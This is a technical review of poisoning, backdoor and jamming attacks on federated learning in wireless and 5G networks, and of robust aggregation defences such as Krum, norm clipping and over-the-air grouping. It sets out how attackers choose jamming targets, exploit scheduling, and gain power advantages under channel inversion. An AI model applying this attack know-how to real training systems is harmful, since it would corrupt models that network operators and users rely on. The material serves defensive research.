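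Neither 2026 study settles the dispute, because neither tests the combination that Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend. Mouri and colleagues did not test norm clipping by itself or an attacker share below 1%. Chen and colleagues tested no defence, and the range they call practical, 1% to 10%, starts at 100 times the 0.01% limit. *OptiGradTrust* (2025), which proposes a defence, calls a share of up to 30% realistic. None of these figures comes from counting attackers in a working system. Shejwalkar and colleagues took theirs from surveys and discussions with experts.

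For a large keyboard app with strict enrolment, the argument that attackers would be a tiny share of participants is persuasive, and norm clipping is probably enough to prevent general degradation. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues gives some support for preferring simple rules. Norm clipping beat the trimmed mean in all four columns of the table, even though the benchmark used much higher attacker shares. But clipping hardly reduced the success rate of backdoors and other data attacks on the digits, which was 75.6% with clipping and 76.7% with plain averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues did not study backdoors, so their reassuring results do not apply to those attacks.

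### Twenty base stations are not a million phones

Base stations that train a model for their own network form a much smaller group. In a network of 20, one compromised station makes up 5% of the participants, which is the smallest attacker share possible, and three make up 15%. If all 20 take part in every round, there is no random selection that could leave the attackers out of some rounds.

Norm clipping gives much less protection in such a group. Three malicious stations out of 20 can move the average by up to 15% of the maximum update length in every round, whereas attackers with a 0.01% share can move it by at most 0.01% of that length on average. Three attackers are well within Krum's formal limit of eight out of 20, which *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) adopts as the maximum in its backdoor experiments. But staying within that limit guarantees only that the error is bounded, and the bound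 may be too loose to be useful when stations have very different traffic.

Shejwalkar and colleagues treat federations of up to 100 members, typically banks or hospitals, as a separate case. Such members sign contracts and employ professionals to maintain their systems, so the researchers consider it unlikely that an attacker could break into several of them and stay there. They therefore test only data poisoning, which had no effect even under plain averaging. Their experiments do not show what happens if an attacker has already taken over a member and sends false updates from it.

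The comparison with banks also has a weakness when one operator owns all the base stations. Twenty banks have separate staff and systems, but 20 base stations may share software and a management system. The operator's professional security makes a break-in less likely, but a single flaw or stolen password could give an attacker most or nearly all of the stations at once, and no rule that relies on an honest majority would help.

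The benchmark's closest match is its test on non-IID photographs, with four attackers among 20 devices. Among the rules in the table, accuracy in that test ranged from 24.2% with bucketing to 69.3% with FLTrust, so the choice of rule matters a lot in a group this small. The benchmark covers only image recognition, so it is unknown whether the rules would rank the same way for traffic forecasts.

### Which tests to distrust

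Raj P V and colleagues note that studies use different datasets, ways of dividing the data, attack settings and measures of success, which makes defences hard to compare. Some common choices also tend to make defences look more effective than they are.

The most serious weakness in a test is using only attacks that take no account of the defence. *OptiGradTrust* assumes that attackers may collude and know the global model, but the five attacks it lists follow fixed recipes, such as multiplying an update by ten, reversing its sign or adding noise. A real attacker who knew the rule would look for the most harmful update that it accepts. A good test includes an attack designed for the defence, as well as simple ones like random noise, which did a lot of damage in the benchmark.

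Results on IID data are weak evidence of how a rule will perform in a network whose cells have different traffic. In the benchmark, the median lost almost 40 points on the digits when the data changed from IID to non-IID, with the same attacks and attacker share. XFED was also tested on IID data when it defeated five defences at a 5% attacker share, so that result may not hold in such a network.

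Testing a defence at only one share of attackers can make it look reliable by luck. In the tests by Mouri and colleagues, FoolsGold did badly with few attackers, improved as their number grew, and then got worse again. Results from only the middle of that range would have supported using it. For 20 base stations, a useful test would cover every number of attackers from zero up to the rule's limit.

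That range should include zero attackers, because a defence can do harm even when nobody is attacking. In tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues on non-IID photographs with 1,000 honest devices, plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum 86.2% and the median 84.2%, but Krum only 46.9%. Few papers that report how many attackers a filter caught also report how many honest devices it excluded. *FLARE* (2025) warns that honest participants with rare data may be excluded.

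Suppose 10 of 1,000 devices are malicious, and a filter catches nine of them but also rejects 5% of the honest ones. Despite its 90% detection rate, about 50 of the roughly 59 devices it rejects are honest. With non-IID data, it may reject the same honest devices in every round.

Some rules exclude honest participants by design. With 20 base stations and an expected three attackers, Multi-Krum averages at most 11 updates, so it leaves out at least six of the 17 honest stations in every round. Even if those six always included the station beside the stadium, average accuracy across the network could still look fine.

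## What do noise, jamming and scarce bandwidth do to attacks and defences?

If each device's update arrives separately, the server can compare the updates and apply any of the robust rules. But a radio link can distort or lose honest updates, and jammers can block them. The network also determines which devices transmit in each round, and therefore how many of the updates that arrive are malicious.

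### How a bad link makes honest updates look false

Most modern links are digital. The device adds redundant bits to its update, and the receiver uses them to correct errors and to check whether any remain. The update therefore arrives exactly as the device sent it or not at all, though noise increases the time and energy needed to send it. In analogue transmission, each parameter sets the strength of a signal, so noise slightly alters every value.

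These small changes add up. If the noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of σ, it moves an update with d parameters by about σ√d. For the digit-recognition network with 199,210 parameters, a σ of 0.01 moves the update by about 4.5. One device may have noise with three times the standard deviation because of fading, the rise and fall of a signal as a device moves or as reflections cancel out. Even if all the devices computed the same update, the squared distance from this device's update to each of the others would be about five times the squared distance between any two of the others. Krum, which scores updates by squared distance, would almost never choose this device's update.

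On digital links, packet loss can make a device miss the latest global model, so it may train on an old one and send an outdated update. If the updates from two of three stadium base stations are lost, the third station's update looks more like an outlier because no similar updates remain. *Reliable Federated Learning for Mobile Networks* (2019) lists low energy and fast movement among the reasons honest devices unintentionally contribute poor data.

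### Noise that builds up from device to device

Noise does more harm when devices train without a server and pass models directly to one another. Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *FedSharp*, simulated 100 devices in a ring. Each device combines models from those before it, trains the result on its own data, and sends it to those after it. Every model therefore contains noise from many earlier transmissions. They estimate the variance of this noise in each parameter as

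v ≈ σ² / (2 × q × η × h)

Here σ² is the variance one link adds, and q is the number of received models a device averages. The learning rate η is the size of the training steps, and h measures how sharply the error rises as the parameters move away from their best values.

Training gradually removes old noise, but more slowly as the step size η shrinks. In the simulation, η falls from 0.03 to about 0.002 over 500 rounds. With σ = 0.01, h = 1 and no averaging, the formula gives a standard deviation that grows from about 0.04 to 0.16, which is sixteen times the noise of one link. Averaging 33 models keeps it below 0.03.

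The noise also helps attackers. In the "hidden attack", a malicious device averages the honest models, makes a large change to one parameter and sends the result. Averaging cancels most of the noise, so this false model can perform better on another device's data than any honest model. A device that picks the model that performs best on its data will often pick the attacker's.

The defence, also called FedSharp, assumes that at most 33 of the 100 devices are malicious. Each device keeps the latest models from the 66 devices before it, at least 33 of which must be honest, and takes five steps.

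1. It calculates the median of the models for each parameter and measures how each model deviates from it. If one parameter deviates far more than the model's other parameters do, the device rejects the model. This catches the hidden attack.
2. It tests the remaining models on a sample of its own data and keeps the 33 with the lowest error.
3. It averages them, which reduces the variance of the latest link noise by a factor of up to 33.
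4. It trains the average with a penalty that favours parameter values at which small disturbances do little harm. The penalty grows as noise accumulates.
5. A second penalty keeps the trained model close to the average, so that a device with unusual data does not pull it too far.

With 33 malicious devices, FedSharp reached 93.5% to 94.9% accuracy on handwritten digits. Basil, an earlier method that picks the single best-performing model, reached 29.4% to 38.1%. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, FedSharp reached 32.8% to 48.8% and Basil reached 10.0% to 30.5%.

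Noise, rather than the attackers, causes much of this gap. Basil rejected every false model that contained only random values, but its accuracy on the photographs still fell to the level of guessing, as it did without malicious devices. It was more accurate on the photographs under the hidden attack because the attackers' averaged models contained less noise.

FedSharp also uses more resources. Each device receives models from 66 others, compared with ten in the Basil tests, and takes five training steps per turn instead of one. The comparison is by training round, so it does not show which method does better for the same energy or bandwidth. On non-IID photographs under the hidden attack, FedSharp reached 33.0%, and a version of Basil in which devices share some of their raw data reached 31.6%. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a single run is not enough to establish a difference this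 small.

The noise in the simulation is the error left over from analogue transmission. An error-correcting digital link would avoid most of the problem but would need extra bits and repeated transmissions.

### Jamming by an outsider

A jammer transmits interference on the frequencies the devices use. It needs no credentials and never joins the training, so checks at enrolment do not stop it.

*Jamming Attacks on Federated Learning in Wireless Networks* (Shi and Sagduyu, 2022) simulates ten sensors that learn to tell two kinds of radio signal apart. The server takes a plain average of their uploads. A jammer can block uploads, downloads of the global model, or both, but only for a limited number of devices per round.

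The best uploads to jam are those from the devices whose own models perform worst, because these devices probably hold data that the others lack. When the jammer attacks downloads instead, it picks the devices whose models perform best. To rank the devices, it overhears their models for three rounds and measures how far each model is from the average, taking a large distance as a sign of low accuracy.

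The table shows the global model's accuracy after 100 rounds, in per cent. Without jamming it was 94.4%.

| Links jammed | One device, always the same | One per round on average, changing | Two devices, always the same | Two per round on average, changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads | 91.4 | 90.3 | 87.3 | 93.6 |
| Downloads | 63.1 | 93.5 | 60.5 | 93.9 |
| Both | 64.1 | 92.1 | 60.5 | 91.9 |

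Jamming one device's downloads did far more damage than jamming its uploads. A device that never receives the global model keeps training its own old one, and the server keeps averaging in the result, so an honest device in effect becomes a source of harmful updates. Switching between targets barely worked because it gave each device a chance to catch up. A server could limit the damage by checking which version of the global model each update started from and discarding updates based on old versions.

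The choice of target matters, but less than the paper's headline comparison suggests. Shi and Sagduyu compare the 63.1% accuracy with 95.1% when the jammed device is chosen at random. When they jammed each device's downloads in turn, accuracy ranged from 63.1% to 96.2% and averaged about 86%, so jamming their randomly chosen device did unusually little harm. The jammer would also have trouble ranking devices that encrypted their models, though Shi and Sagduyu suggest that it could instead watch how the devices act on their predictions.

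Even when 5G traffic is encrypted, the base station sends unencrypted announcements of which device should use which resource blocks and how much data they will carry. Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain (2026), in *FLINT*, recorded these announcements on a testbed with a real 5G cell and three training devices. They could usually use the timing of downloads, pauses and uploads to tell which of three types of neural network a device was training. They then jammed the uploads of selected devices.

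When the server waited for every device, jamming slowed training. With a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, jammed rounds took an average of 243 seconds instead of 44, and total training time rose by 152%. With a recurrent network, which processes sequences, jammed rounds took 195 seconds instead of 26, and total training time rose by 157%. Final accuracy hardly changed. The convolutional network reached 89.4% with jamming and 89.2% without, and the recurrent network reached 90.5% with jamming and 91.8% without.

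When the server instead updated the model as each upload arrived, jamming no longer delayed training, but it increased the model's error. After one short burst, the error kept rising for about 15 more updates before it recovered. Continuous jamming did more lasting harm. An operator's policy on late devices therefore affects whether jamming delays training or makes the model less accurate. The standard 3GPP procedure leaves this choice to the server.

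Shuvo and colleagues argue that knowing the network type makes targeted jamming possible. But jamming delayed both types severely when the server waited, so an attacker who only wants to slow training may not need to know the type. Picking out the right devices could be harder in a busy cell. In a separate test, the classifier mistook 89% of unfamiliar traffic for one of the three network types.

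Jamming can also isolate devices that train without a server. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) simulates a jammer that cuts off the best-performing vehicles first. Once it has cut every link, each vehicle can learn only from its own data, and average accuracy is 68%.

### Scheduling changes the attacker share

A robust rule tolerates a certain number of malicious updates per round, and scheduling affects how many arrive. Suppose 10 of 100 devices are malicious, and the network has room for 10 uploads per round. If it picks 10 devices at random, one will be malicious on average. But about 6% of rounds will contain three or more, enough to defeat a rule set to tolerate two.

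Random selection is also inefficient, because devices with weak signals need more time or bandwidth to upload. Suppose the network instead picks ten at random from the 30 devices with the strongest signals, and all ten attackers are close enough to the base station to be among those 30. Then 75% of rounds contain three or more malicious devices. In 17% of rounds, at least half of the ten are malicious, which can defeat even the median, compared with fewer than one round in a thousand under random selection from all 100. If the network always picked the ten devices with the strongest signals, all ten could be malicious.

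The attackers can gain this advantage just by moving closer or using a better antenna. They can also claim to have more data than they do if the scheduler relies on devices to report how much they have.

Losing honest uploads can further raise the share of malicious updates. Krum needs at least seven updates to tolerate two attackers. Suppose the network schedules eight honest devices and two malicious ones, and the malicious ones always get through. If each honest upload has a 30% chance of failing, fewer than seven updates will arrive in about 19% of rounds. A jammer who blocks four honest uploads can cause this in any round. The server should therefore check that enough updates have arrived to meet the rule's minimum, and skip or repeat the round if they haven't.

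### The cost of discarded updates

Preparing for more attackers makes a rule safer but wastes more uploads. According to the figures in *LiBRA* (2026), with ten updates and a setting of two attackers, Krum uses one update and the version of Multi-Krum that repeats the selection uses at most three. In the scheduling example with random selection from all 100 devices, raising the setting from two attackers to three would reduce the share of rounds in which it is too low from 6% to 0.8%, but Multi-Krum could then use only one of the ten updates.

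For the small digit-recognition network, each upload occupies one resource block for about 9 seconds when the signal is good. If Multi-Krum uses three of ten updates, about 62 of the 89 seconds of transmission go to updates it discards. A phone transmitting at 0.2 watts spends about 1.8 joules on each discarded upload, or about 7 joules at the edge of the cell, on top of the energy for training. These figures are calculated from the Multi-Krum rule and the capacity formula, not measured.

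The server still needs the unused updates to judge which ones are close together. But an average of three updates varies more from round to round than an average of ten, so training may need more rounds. *FLARE*, which weights devices by reputation, reportedly keeps convergence within 30% of training without an attack. If that means up to 30% more rounds, devices would also send up to 30% more updates.

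Norm clipping and the median have an advantage when bandwidth is scarce, because neither discards whole updates. Under the median, each update can still influence some of the parameters.

### Honest devices that get shut out

Some schemes choose which devices may take part before averaging their updates. In *SHFL* (2024), by Tavallaie, Thilakarathna and colleagues, edge servers near the devices combine local updates and pass the result to a central server. Each edge server ranks its devices by how far their models are from the global model. In the paper's example, an edge server has ten devices, of which up to three may be attackers. It drops the three furthest devices and picks three at random from the other seven.

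If only one of the ten is malicious, the server still drops at least two honest devices. The random draw gives the remaining seven an equal chance, but the stadium's base station is never chosen if it is always among the three furthest. To rank all ten devices again, the server also needs a recent model from each, including those it will not use. If it saves bandwidth by no longer asking a dropped device for updates, that device cannot show that it is honest.

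A malicious device can rank well by keeping its updates close to the global model. In the eavesdropping attack by Li, Zheng and colleagues, the false updates were closer to the global model than the honest ones were, so this ranking would have favoured the attacker.

A poor connection can further reduce the influence of an honest device with unusual data. Suppose the scheduler picks such a device half as often as others because its signal is weak, and a filter then rejects half of its updates. Its data would influence the model in a quarter as many rounds.

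*FLARE* tries to avoid permanently excluding suspicious devices by giving them less weight and letting them regain trust, although it still excludes the least trusted. A device that had connection problems for a few rounds can therefore recover. Lowering a device's weight saves no bandwidth, because its upload takes up the same resource blocks whatever weight the server gives it.

### Choosing devices by trust as well as signal

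*Robust Federated Learning in Unreliable Wireless Networks* (2025) reviews many schemes that choose devices and divide bandwidth or power to make up for failed transmissions. Their aims include faster training and lower energy use. A few other schemes also consider how much the server trusts each device.

Taïk, Moudoud and Cherkaoui (2022), in *Data-Quality Based Scheduling for Federated Edge Learning*, give each device a value:

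value = ω₁ × reputation + ω₂ × diversity

The weights ω₁ and ω₂ are configurable. Diversity depends on how varied the device's data are, how many examples it has, and how often the model has already trained on them. The scheduler tries to maximise the total value of the selected devices within the available bandwidth and the round's deadline. Finding the best selection is computationally hard, so the scheduler ranks devices by value per unit of bandwidth and selects them in that order.

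This ranking can let a strong signal make up for a bad reputation. Suppose reputation and diversity each have a weight of 0.5. An honest device at the edge of the cell has a reputation of 1 and a diversity of 0.8, so its value is 0.9. It needs three units of bandwidth, which gives it 0.3 per unit. A malicious device near the base station claims the same diversity but has a reputation of only 0.2. Its value is 0.5, but it needs only one unit, so it ranks higher than the honest device. A minimum reputation for taking part would prevent this, but it risks excluding a larger number of honest devices.

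The reputation itself has weaknesses. The server tests each model on public data and compares the result with the accuracy that the device reports from its own data:

new reputation = old reputation − η × (β₁ × (reported − average) + β₂ × (reported − tested))

Here η, β₁ and β₂ are settings, and "average" is the average accuracy across devices. A malicious device that claims high accuracy for a bad model loses reputation. An honest device whose data contains only two kinds of digit also loses reputation, because its model does well on its own data and badly on the full test. A malicious device could also gain reputation by sending a bad model and truthfully reporting its low accuracy. For example, the formula raises the device's reputation if the device reports 30%, the server also finds 30%, and the average is 80%.

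Taïk and colleagues simulated 50 devices that shared 1 megahertz of bandwidth, five of which relabelled certain digits. Diversity mattered most in the early rounds and reputation in the later ones. They did not test false updates written directly by the attacker. They also warn that the scheme may mistake honest outliers for attackers, and suggest that grouping similar devices could help.

Kianpisheh, Taleb and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning based Moving Target Defence for Federated Learning against Poisoning Attack*, try to predict which devices an attacker is about to use. A neural network examines the traffic sent to each device for signs that someone is taking control of it. The scheduler then chooses participants to minimise the sum, over all rounds and devices, of

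α × error + β × time

where α and β set the relative importance of accuracy and speed. The time includes training, uploading, aggregation, downloading and applying the model. The scheduler must leave out any device that the network considers compromised with high confidence.

Among the remaining devices, the scheduler can shorten the round by leaving out an honest one with a weak signal, but the model then loses what that device has learned. When the network's confidence in a device is between 40% and 60%, leaving it out may stop an attack or may waste good data.

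The simulation had two base stations and ten devices in moving vehicles, and calculated transmission times from formulas. The approach suits detecting botnet attacks, because a botnet has to send instructions to its devices. It would be much less likely to detect an owner who falsifies data on their own device, since no outside instructions would arrive.

### Auditors and blockchains

A server without its own trusted data can ask another organisation to check the updates. *FL-OA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an auditor that holds suitable data and trains its own model on it in each round. The server forwards every update to the auditor, which returns a score and a reduced update containing only the parameters it considers important. The server then averages the reduced updates, weighted by their scores.

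The server and auditor can communicate by cable, so their traffic need not use radio capacity. The extra work on the devices is harder to avoid, because each device calculates two gradients per training step instead of one to make honest updates more alike. This roughly doubles the computation. If a device doubled its processor's clock rate to finish in the same time, its computing energy would be eight times the original under the energy model used by Gao and colleagues. This figure is calculated from the design rather than measured on a phone.

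Keeping reputation records on one server takes few resources, but keeping them on a blockchain takes more. A blockchain is a record that several computers keep jointly and extend only when enough of them agree, so it is hard for any one of them to alter. *Reliable Federated Learning for Mobile Networks* proposes storing reputation scores on a blockchain to prevent tampering.

*Trustworthy Federated Learning via Blockchain* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) uses a blockchain to check every round of training. Its design has several edge servers.

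1. The devices sign their updates and upload them to one of the servers, which combines them with Multi-Krum.
2. This server puts all the updates and the new global model into a block and sends it to the other servers.
3. The other servers check the signatures and repeat the calculation.
4. The servers exchange short messages to confirm that enough of them agree. If they do, the devices download the new model. If not, another server takes over and the round starts again.

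The system works as long as fewer than a third of the servers are malicious, so a group of four can tolerate one. The blockchain protects against a server that miscalculates or tampers with the model, but not against devices that send false updates, because the servers can still agree on the average of those updates. Multi-Krum protects against malicious devices, and it would work the same way on a single server.

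In the simulation, malicious devices sent random parameters. With 40% of devices malicious, accuracy on handwritten digits was 97.9% with Multi-Krum and 86.4% with plain averaging. With 70% malicious, both fell to about 11%. Random parameters are easy for Multi-Krum to filter out, so these results are weak evidence of how well it handles updates designed to look honest.

A block for K devices contains K + 1 models. With ten devices and the small digit-recognition network, the block is about 70 million bits. Sending it in the same time as one device's upload would take eleven times the bandwidth at the same signal quality. In this design the edge servers communicate by radio and share one band with the devices, so the blocks compete with the uploads for bandwidth. Connecting the servers by cable would avoid this.

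Yang and colleagues use a reinforcement learning model to divide bandwidth and transmit power so as to minimise the average time per round over the whole of training. Total bandwidth is limited in every round, while power is limited on its long-term average, so the system can use more power when signals are weak and less when they are strong. In simulation, training was faster than with equal or random division, and about as fast as with the best of a million random allocations.

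All of these alternatives include the blockchain, so the comparison does not show how much time the blockchain adds. The times are also calculated from formulas that assume error-free transmission, not measured on a working network. Although the system is meant to be trustworthy, its allocation depends on signal quality and elapsed time, not on trust, so a device that sends random parameters competes for bandwidth on the same terms as an honest one.

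A blockchain can also give a jammer new targets. Some designs use proof of work, in which computers called miners compete to add the next block by solving a puzzle. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes how jamming can keep honest miners from receiving the data they need to take part, which gives malicious miners a better chance of controlling the blockchain.

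## What changes when the radio channel itself adds up the updates?

In over-the-air aggregation, all devices transmit at the same time on the same frequencies, and their radio waves add up on the way to the receiver. The server gets the sum of all the updates in the time one device would need to send its own. This saves a lot of bandwidth, but the server never receives the individual updates, so it cannot apply Krum, the median or any other rule that compares them.

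### How over-the-air aggregation works

The devices use analogue transmission, in which the strength of the signal represents the value of a parameter. They all send their first parameter at the same moment, then their second, and so on. For each parameter, the server receives

y = h₁p₁x₁ + h₂p₂x₂ + … + hₘpₘxₘ + z

Here xₖ is device k's value for the parameter and pₖ is the factor by which the device amplifies it. The channel gain hₖ measures how strongly the signal arrives, and z is noise.

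If every device used the same amplification, those with good channels would count for more in the sum. Channel inversion prevents this. Each device estimates its own gain and sets

pₖ = b / hₖ

where b is the same for all devices. The gains then cancel out, and the server receives

y = b × (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₘ) + z

It divides this by m × b to get the average, plus a small error of z/(m × b).

The device with the weakest channel determines b, because it has to amplify the most. If no device may amplify by more than 1 and the weakest gain is 0.2, b can be at most 0.2. A device with a gain of 1.0 then also amplifies by only 0.2, which takes 4% of its permitted power, because power grows with the square of the amplitude. If the weakest gain were 0.02, b would fall to 0.02 and the error from noise would be ten times as large. Devices with very weak channels therefore usually don't take part in the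 round.

A resource block 180 kilohertz wide can carry about 180,000 signal values per second. Sending the 199,210 parameters of the small digit-recognition network would take about 1.1 seconds, whether from one device or a thousand at once. Over the same block, 20 separate digital uploads would take about three minutes with a good signal.

The devices also have to synchronise their transmissions and know the state of their radio channels. Most simulations of defences assume they do both perfectly, so a real system would probably perform somewhat worse.

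### The attacker's advantage in power

The server receives only the sum of the updates, so it cannot inspect them individually, much as with secure aggregation. *Over-the-Air Federated Learning* (2025), a survey of the technique, still lists robust aggregation as an open challenge because the channel naturally only adds signals.

Analogue transmission limits the attacker in one way, because larger values take more power to send. Sending −50 instead of 1 takes 50 times the amplitude and so 2,500 times the power, whereas on a digital link it takes no extra power. A limit on transmit power therefore caps the size of every device's update, rather like norm clipping.

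Channel inversion weakens this protection because honest devices use only part of their permitted power, while an attacker can use all of it. If the weakest honest channel has a gain of 0.2 and the attacker's has a gain of 1.0, each honest update arrives with a strength of 0.2 and the attacker's with 1.0, so the attacker counts as much as five honest devices while staying within the power limit.

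Suppose four honest devices with gains of 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 each compute an update of +1 for a parameter. A malicious device with a gain of 1.0 sends −1 at full power. The honest signals all arrive at 0.2, the level of the weakest device, so they add up to 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, and the attacker subtracts 1.0. The sum is −0.2, so the parameter falls when it should rise, even though 80% of the devices are honest.

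The attacker might increase its advantage by pretending to have a very weak channel, so that the server lowers b and all honest devices transmit with less power. Excluding devices whose channel gain is below a minimum limits this trick.

### Everyone transmits at full power

In the example, three of the four honest devices could have transmitted more strongly. *BEV-SGD* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a scheme called best effort voting, in which every honest device transmits at its maximum power without trying to equalise the signals. The four honest devices then contribute 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 1.0 = 2.6. The attacker still subtracts only 1.0, which leaves 1.6, so the parameter moves in the right direction.

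Fan and colleagues proved that the most effective way to stop training from converging is to compute an honest gradient, reverse its sign and send it at full power. They then worked out how training proceeds under this attack. With best effort voting, the squared length of the gradient, averaged over T rounds, is at most

(1/√T) × [2LΩ(F₀ − F\*)/(aω²) + a(δ² + ε²σ²/Ω)]

F₀ − F\* is the gap between the model's initial error and the lowest possible error, and L limits how quickly the gradient can change. The honest gradients have a variance of at most δ², ε limits the spread of values within a gradient, and σ² is the noise power. The constant a sets the size of the training steps, and Ω grows with the total power received.

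The most important quantity is ω, the expected strength of all the honest signals minus that of all the malicious ones. If ω is positive and the steps are small enough, the bound shrinks towards zero as training continues.

When all devices have equally good channels on average, ω is positive as long as fewer than half are malicious, but convergence may still be slow. With four attackers among ten such devices, ω is a fifth of its value without an attack, and the first term in the brackets is 35 times as large.

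For channel inversion with U devices, Fan and colleagues put the limit at U/(1 + √(πU)) attackers, or 1.5 out of ten devices. However, their own convergence condition gives a slightly higher limit, U/(1 + √(πU)/2), or 2.6 out of ten. In either case, the tolerable share of attackers falls as the number of devices grows, because the weakest of many channels is likely to be very weak.

In a simulation, ten devices learned to recognise handwritten digits with a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, which means the signal was ten times as strong as the noise. Without an attack, best effort voting was about 2% less accurate than channel inversion. With a single attacker on the weakest channel, both methods worked if the training steps were small enough. With a single attacker on the strongest channel, channel inversion failed but best effort voting still converged. When the attackers were chosen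 at random, channel inversion failed once there were four, while best effort voting converged more slowly.

These results depend on IID data. At full power, a device with a gain of 0.2 has a fifth of the influence of one with a gain of 1.0. This difference matters little if both devices hold similar data, or if their channels change so often that each is sometimes the stronger. But if the stadium's base station always has a weak link to the server, the model learns little from that station's data. Fan and colleagues left non-IID data for later work.

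Best effort voting also does not identify attackers or remove their updates. It strengthens the signals from honest devices, so it helps only if those devices have power to spare. If all the honest devices had gains of 0.2, they would already be transmitting at full power under channel inversion.

### Finding the geometric median from sums

The server can apply at least one robust rule without seeing individual updates. Weiszfeld's algorithm, which approximates the geometric median, needs only a weighted average of the updates at each step. A weighted average is one sum divided by another, and the channel can calculate both sums. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Machine Learning via Over-the-Air Computation* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses this to run the algorithm by radio.

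1. The server broadcasts a guess v, which at first is the current global model.
2. Each device measures the distance from v to its own model wₖ and calculates its weight, which as before is βₖ = 1/max(ε, ‖v − wₖ‖).
3. All devices transmit βₖwₖ and βₖ at the same time, using channel inversion.
4. The server divides the sum of the βₖwₖ by the sum of the βₖ. The result is the new guess.
5. The server and devices repeat these steps until the guess stops changing.

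Each step of the algorithm needs another broadcast and another transmission by every device. The simulation had 50 devices and allowed up to 1,000 steps per round. If the algorithm takes more than 50 steps, 50 separate analogue transmissions would use less airtime and give the server every individual update.

Transmit power is another difficulty. A device whose model is very close to v has a very large weight, so it would have to transmit an extremely strong signal. If all devices scaled their signals down to keep that device within its power limit, noise would drown out the weaker ones. Huang and colleagues cap that device's signal instead, which distorts its message.

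In tests on handwritten digits, the transmit power was 100 times the noise power (20 decibels). The attacking devices either trained on swapped labels or sent models designed to reverse the average. The scheme resisted both attacks and did only slightly worse than the same algorithm over a perfect connection, though the gap widened as the number of attackers grew.

Both attacks falsify a device's model but not its weight. This is a serious gap because the geometric median is robust only if distant updates get little weight, and here each device calculates its own weight. In the earlier example with a false value of −50, the correct weights moved the guess from −7.5 to −0.96 in one step. If the malicious device claimed the same weight as the others, the guess would stay at −7.5. Only the power limit restricts how large a weight it can claim.

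*One-Bit Byzantine-Tolerant Distributed Learning via Over-the-Air Computation* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) takes a different approach that needs only one sum. Each device sends +1 or −1 for every parameter, depending on whether the parameter should rise or fall, and the server follows the majority. A malicious device that follows the power control rules therefore has only one vote per parameter, but if its signal arrives five times as strong, it counts as five votes.

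To make the votes more reliable, the server in one scheme gives several devices overlapping portions of the training data. Each device takes a majority vote over its portions before it transmits. This suits a data centre where the server already holds all the data, but it defeats the purpose of federated learning, which is to train a model without collecting the devices' data.

### Comparing groups instead of devices

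The server can recover some of the lost information by splitting the devices into groups and giving each group its own time slot. The channel still adds up the updates within each group, so the server receives one sum per group and can compare these sums with an ordinary robust rule.

Sifaou and Li (2021), in *Robust Federated Learning via Over-The-Air Computation*, divide the devices into random groups in every round and take the geometric median of the group averages. As with bucketing, each attacker may spoil a different group, so the method is guaranteed to work only if there are fewer than half as many attackers as groups.

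Grouping also reduces the advantage an attacker gains from transmitting at higher power, because even a very strong signal in its own slot spoils only one of the values that the server compares.

They simulated 100 devices in 20 groups, again at 20 decibels. Nine devices sent random noise in place of their updates. Plain over-the-air averaging failed, but the grouped version quickly learned to recognise handwritten digits.

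Nine is the largest number of attackers that the guarantee allows with 20 groups, and the guarantee is weak at that point. The bound on the model's remaining error is proportional to C², where

C = (2 − 2α)/(1 − 2α)

and α is the number of attackers divided by the number of groups. Without attackers, C² is 4. With five attackers it is 9, and with nine it is 121, or about 30 times the value without an attack.

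Non-IID data cause problems even without an attack. *Over-The-Air Federated Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (Sifaou and Li, 2022) addresses this by mixing the group averages before taking the median. The server repeatedly draws s group averages at random, using each at most s times overall, and averages each draw. This makes honest values more alike but spreads false ones more widely, much as bucketing does. The table shows a neural network's percentage accuracy on handwritten digits after 500 rounds, with 20 groups.

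| Malicious devices | Non-IID, no mixing | Non-IID, s = 2 | Non-IID, s = 3 | IID, no mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 90.3 | 93.8 | 95.3 |
| 2 | 68.0 | 92.6 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| 5 | 68.1 | 92.8 | 95.5 | 95.3 |

Without mixing, non-IID data cost almost 30 percentage points, far more than any attack in the table. Mixing recovers nearly all of the loss.

The table is weaker evidence of resistance to attack. On non-IID data, accuracy was slightly higher with malicious devices than without them, so these attacks did no visible harm. Mixing also lowers the number of attackers the guarantee covers, to fewer than G/(2s) for G groups. With 20 groups, that is at most four attackers when s is 2 and three when s is 3, so the tests with five attackers exceeded the limit in both cases.

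### How many groups are worth the bandwidth?

Each group needs its own resource block for as long as it takes to send an update. More groups make the comparison more robust but use up the bandwidth that over-the-air aggregation was meant to save.

Suppose two of 20 participating devices are malicious. With four random groups of five, the server needs four blocks. Once the first attacker is in a group, 15 of the 19 remaining places are in other groups, so the two attackers end up in different groups in about 79% of draws. Two of the four groups are then contaminated, so the clean groups are not a majority. With ten groups of two, the server needs ten blocks, but at least eight groups are always clean.

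The table compares the possible ways to divide the devices into equal groups. The last column counts the honest devices whose group contains no attacker when the two attackers are in different groups.

| Groups | Blocks per round | Chance that clean groups are not a majority | Honest devices in clean groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 group of 20 | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 groups of 10 | 2 | 100% | 0 |
| 4 groups of 5 | 4 | 79% | 10 |
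| 5 groups of 4 | 5 | 0% | 12 |
| 10 groups of 2 | 10 | 0% | 16 |
| 20 separate devices | 20 | 0% | 18 |

Using five groups instead of four takes one extra block and guarantees a clean majority. Increasing the number to ten doubles the bandwidth and saves four more honest devices from contamination. In a fixed amount of airtime, the server could run twice as many rounds with five groups as with ten. Ten groups might still be better for non-IID data, because with five the median is a cruder estimate and a rare kind of data is more likely to be lost with a contaminated group.

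With f attackers, the server needs at least 2f + 1 groups, however many devices there are. Grouping therefore saves the most bandwidth when a large population contains few attackers. With 1,000 devices and ten attackers, 21 blocks could replace 1,000, although each attacker would spoil the contributions of about 47 honest devices. With 20 devices and nine attackers, the server would need 19 groups, so over-the-air aggregation would save only one block.

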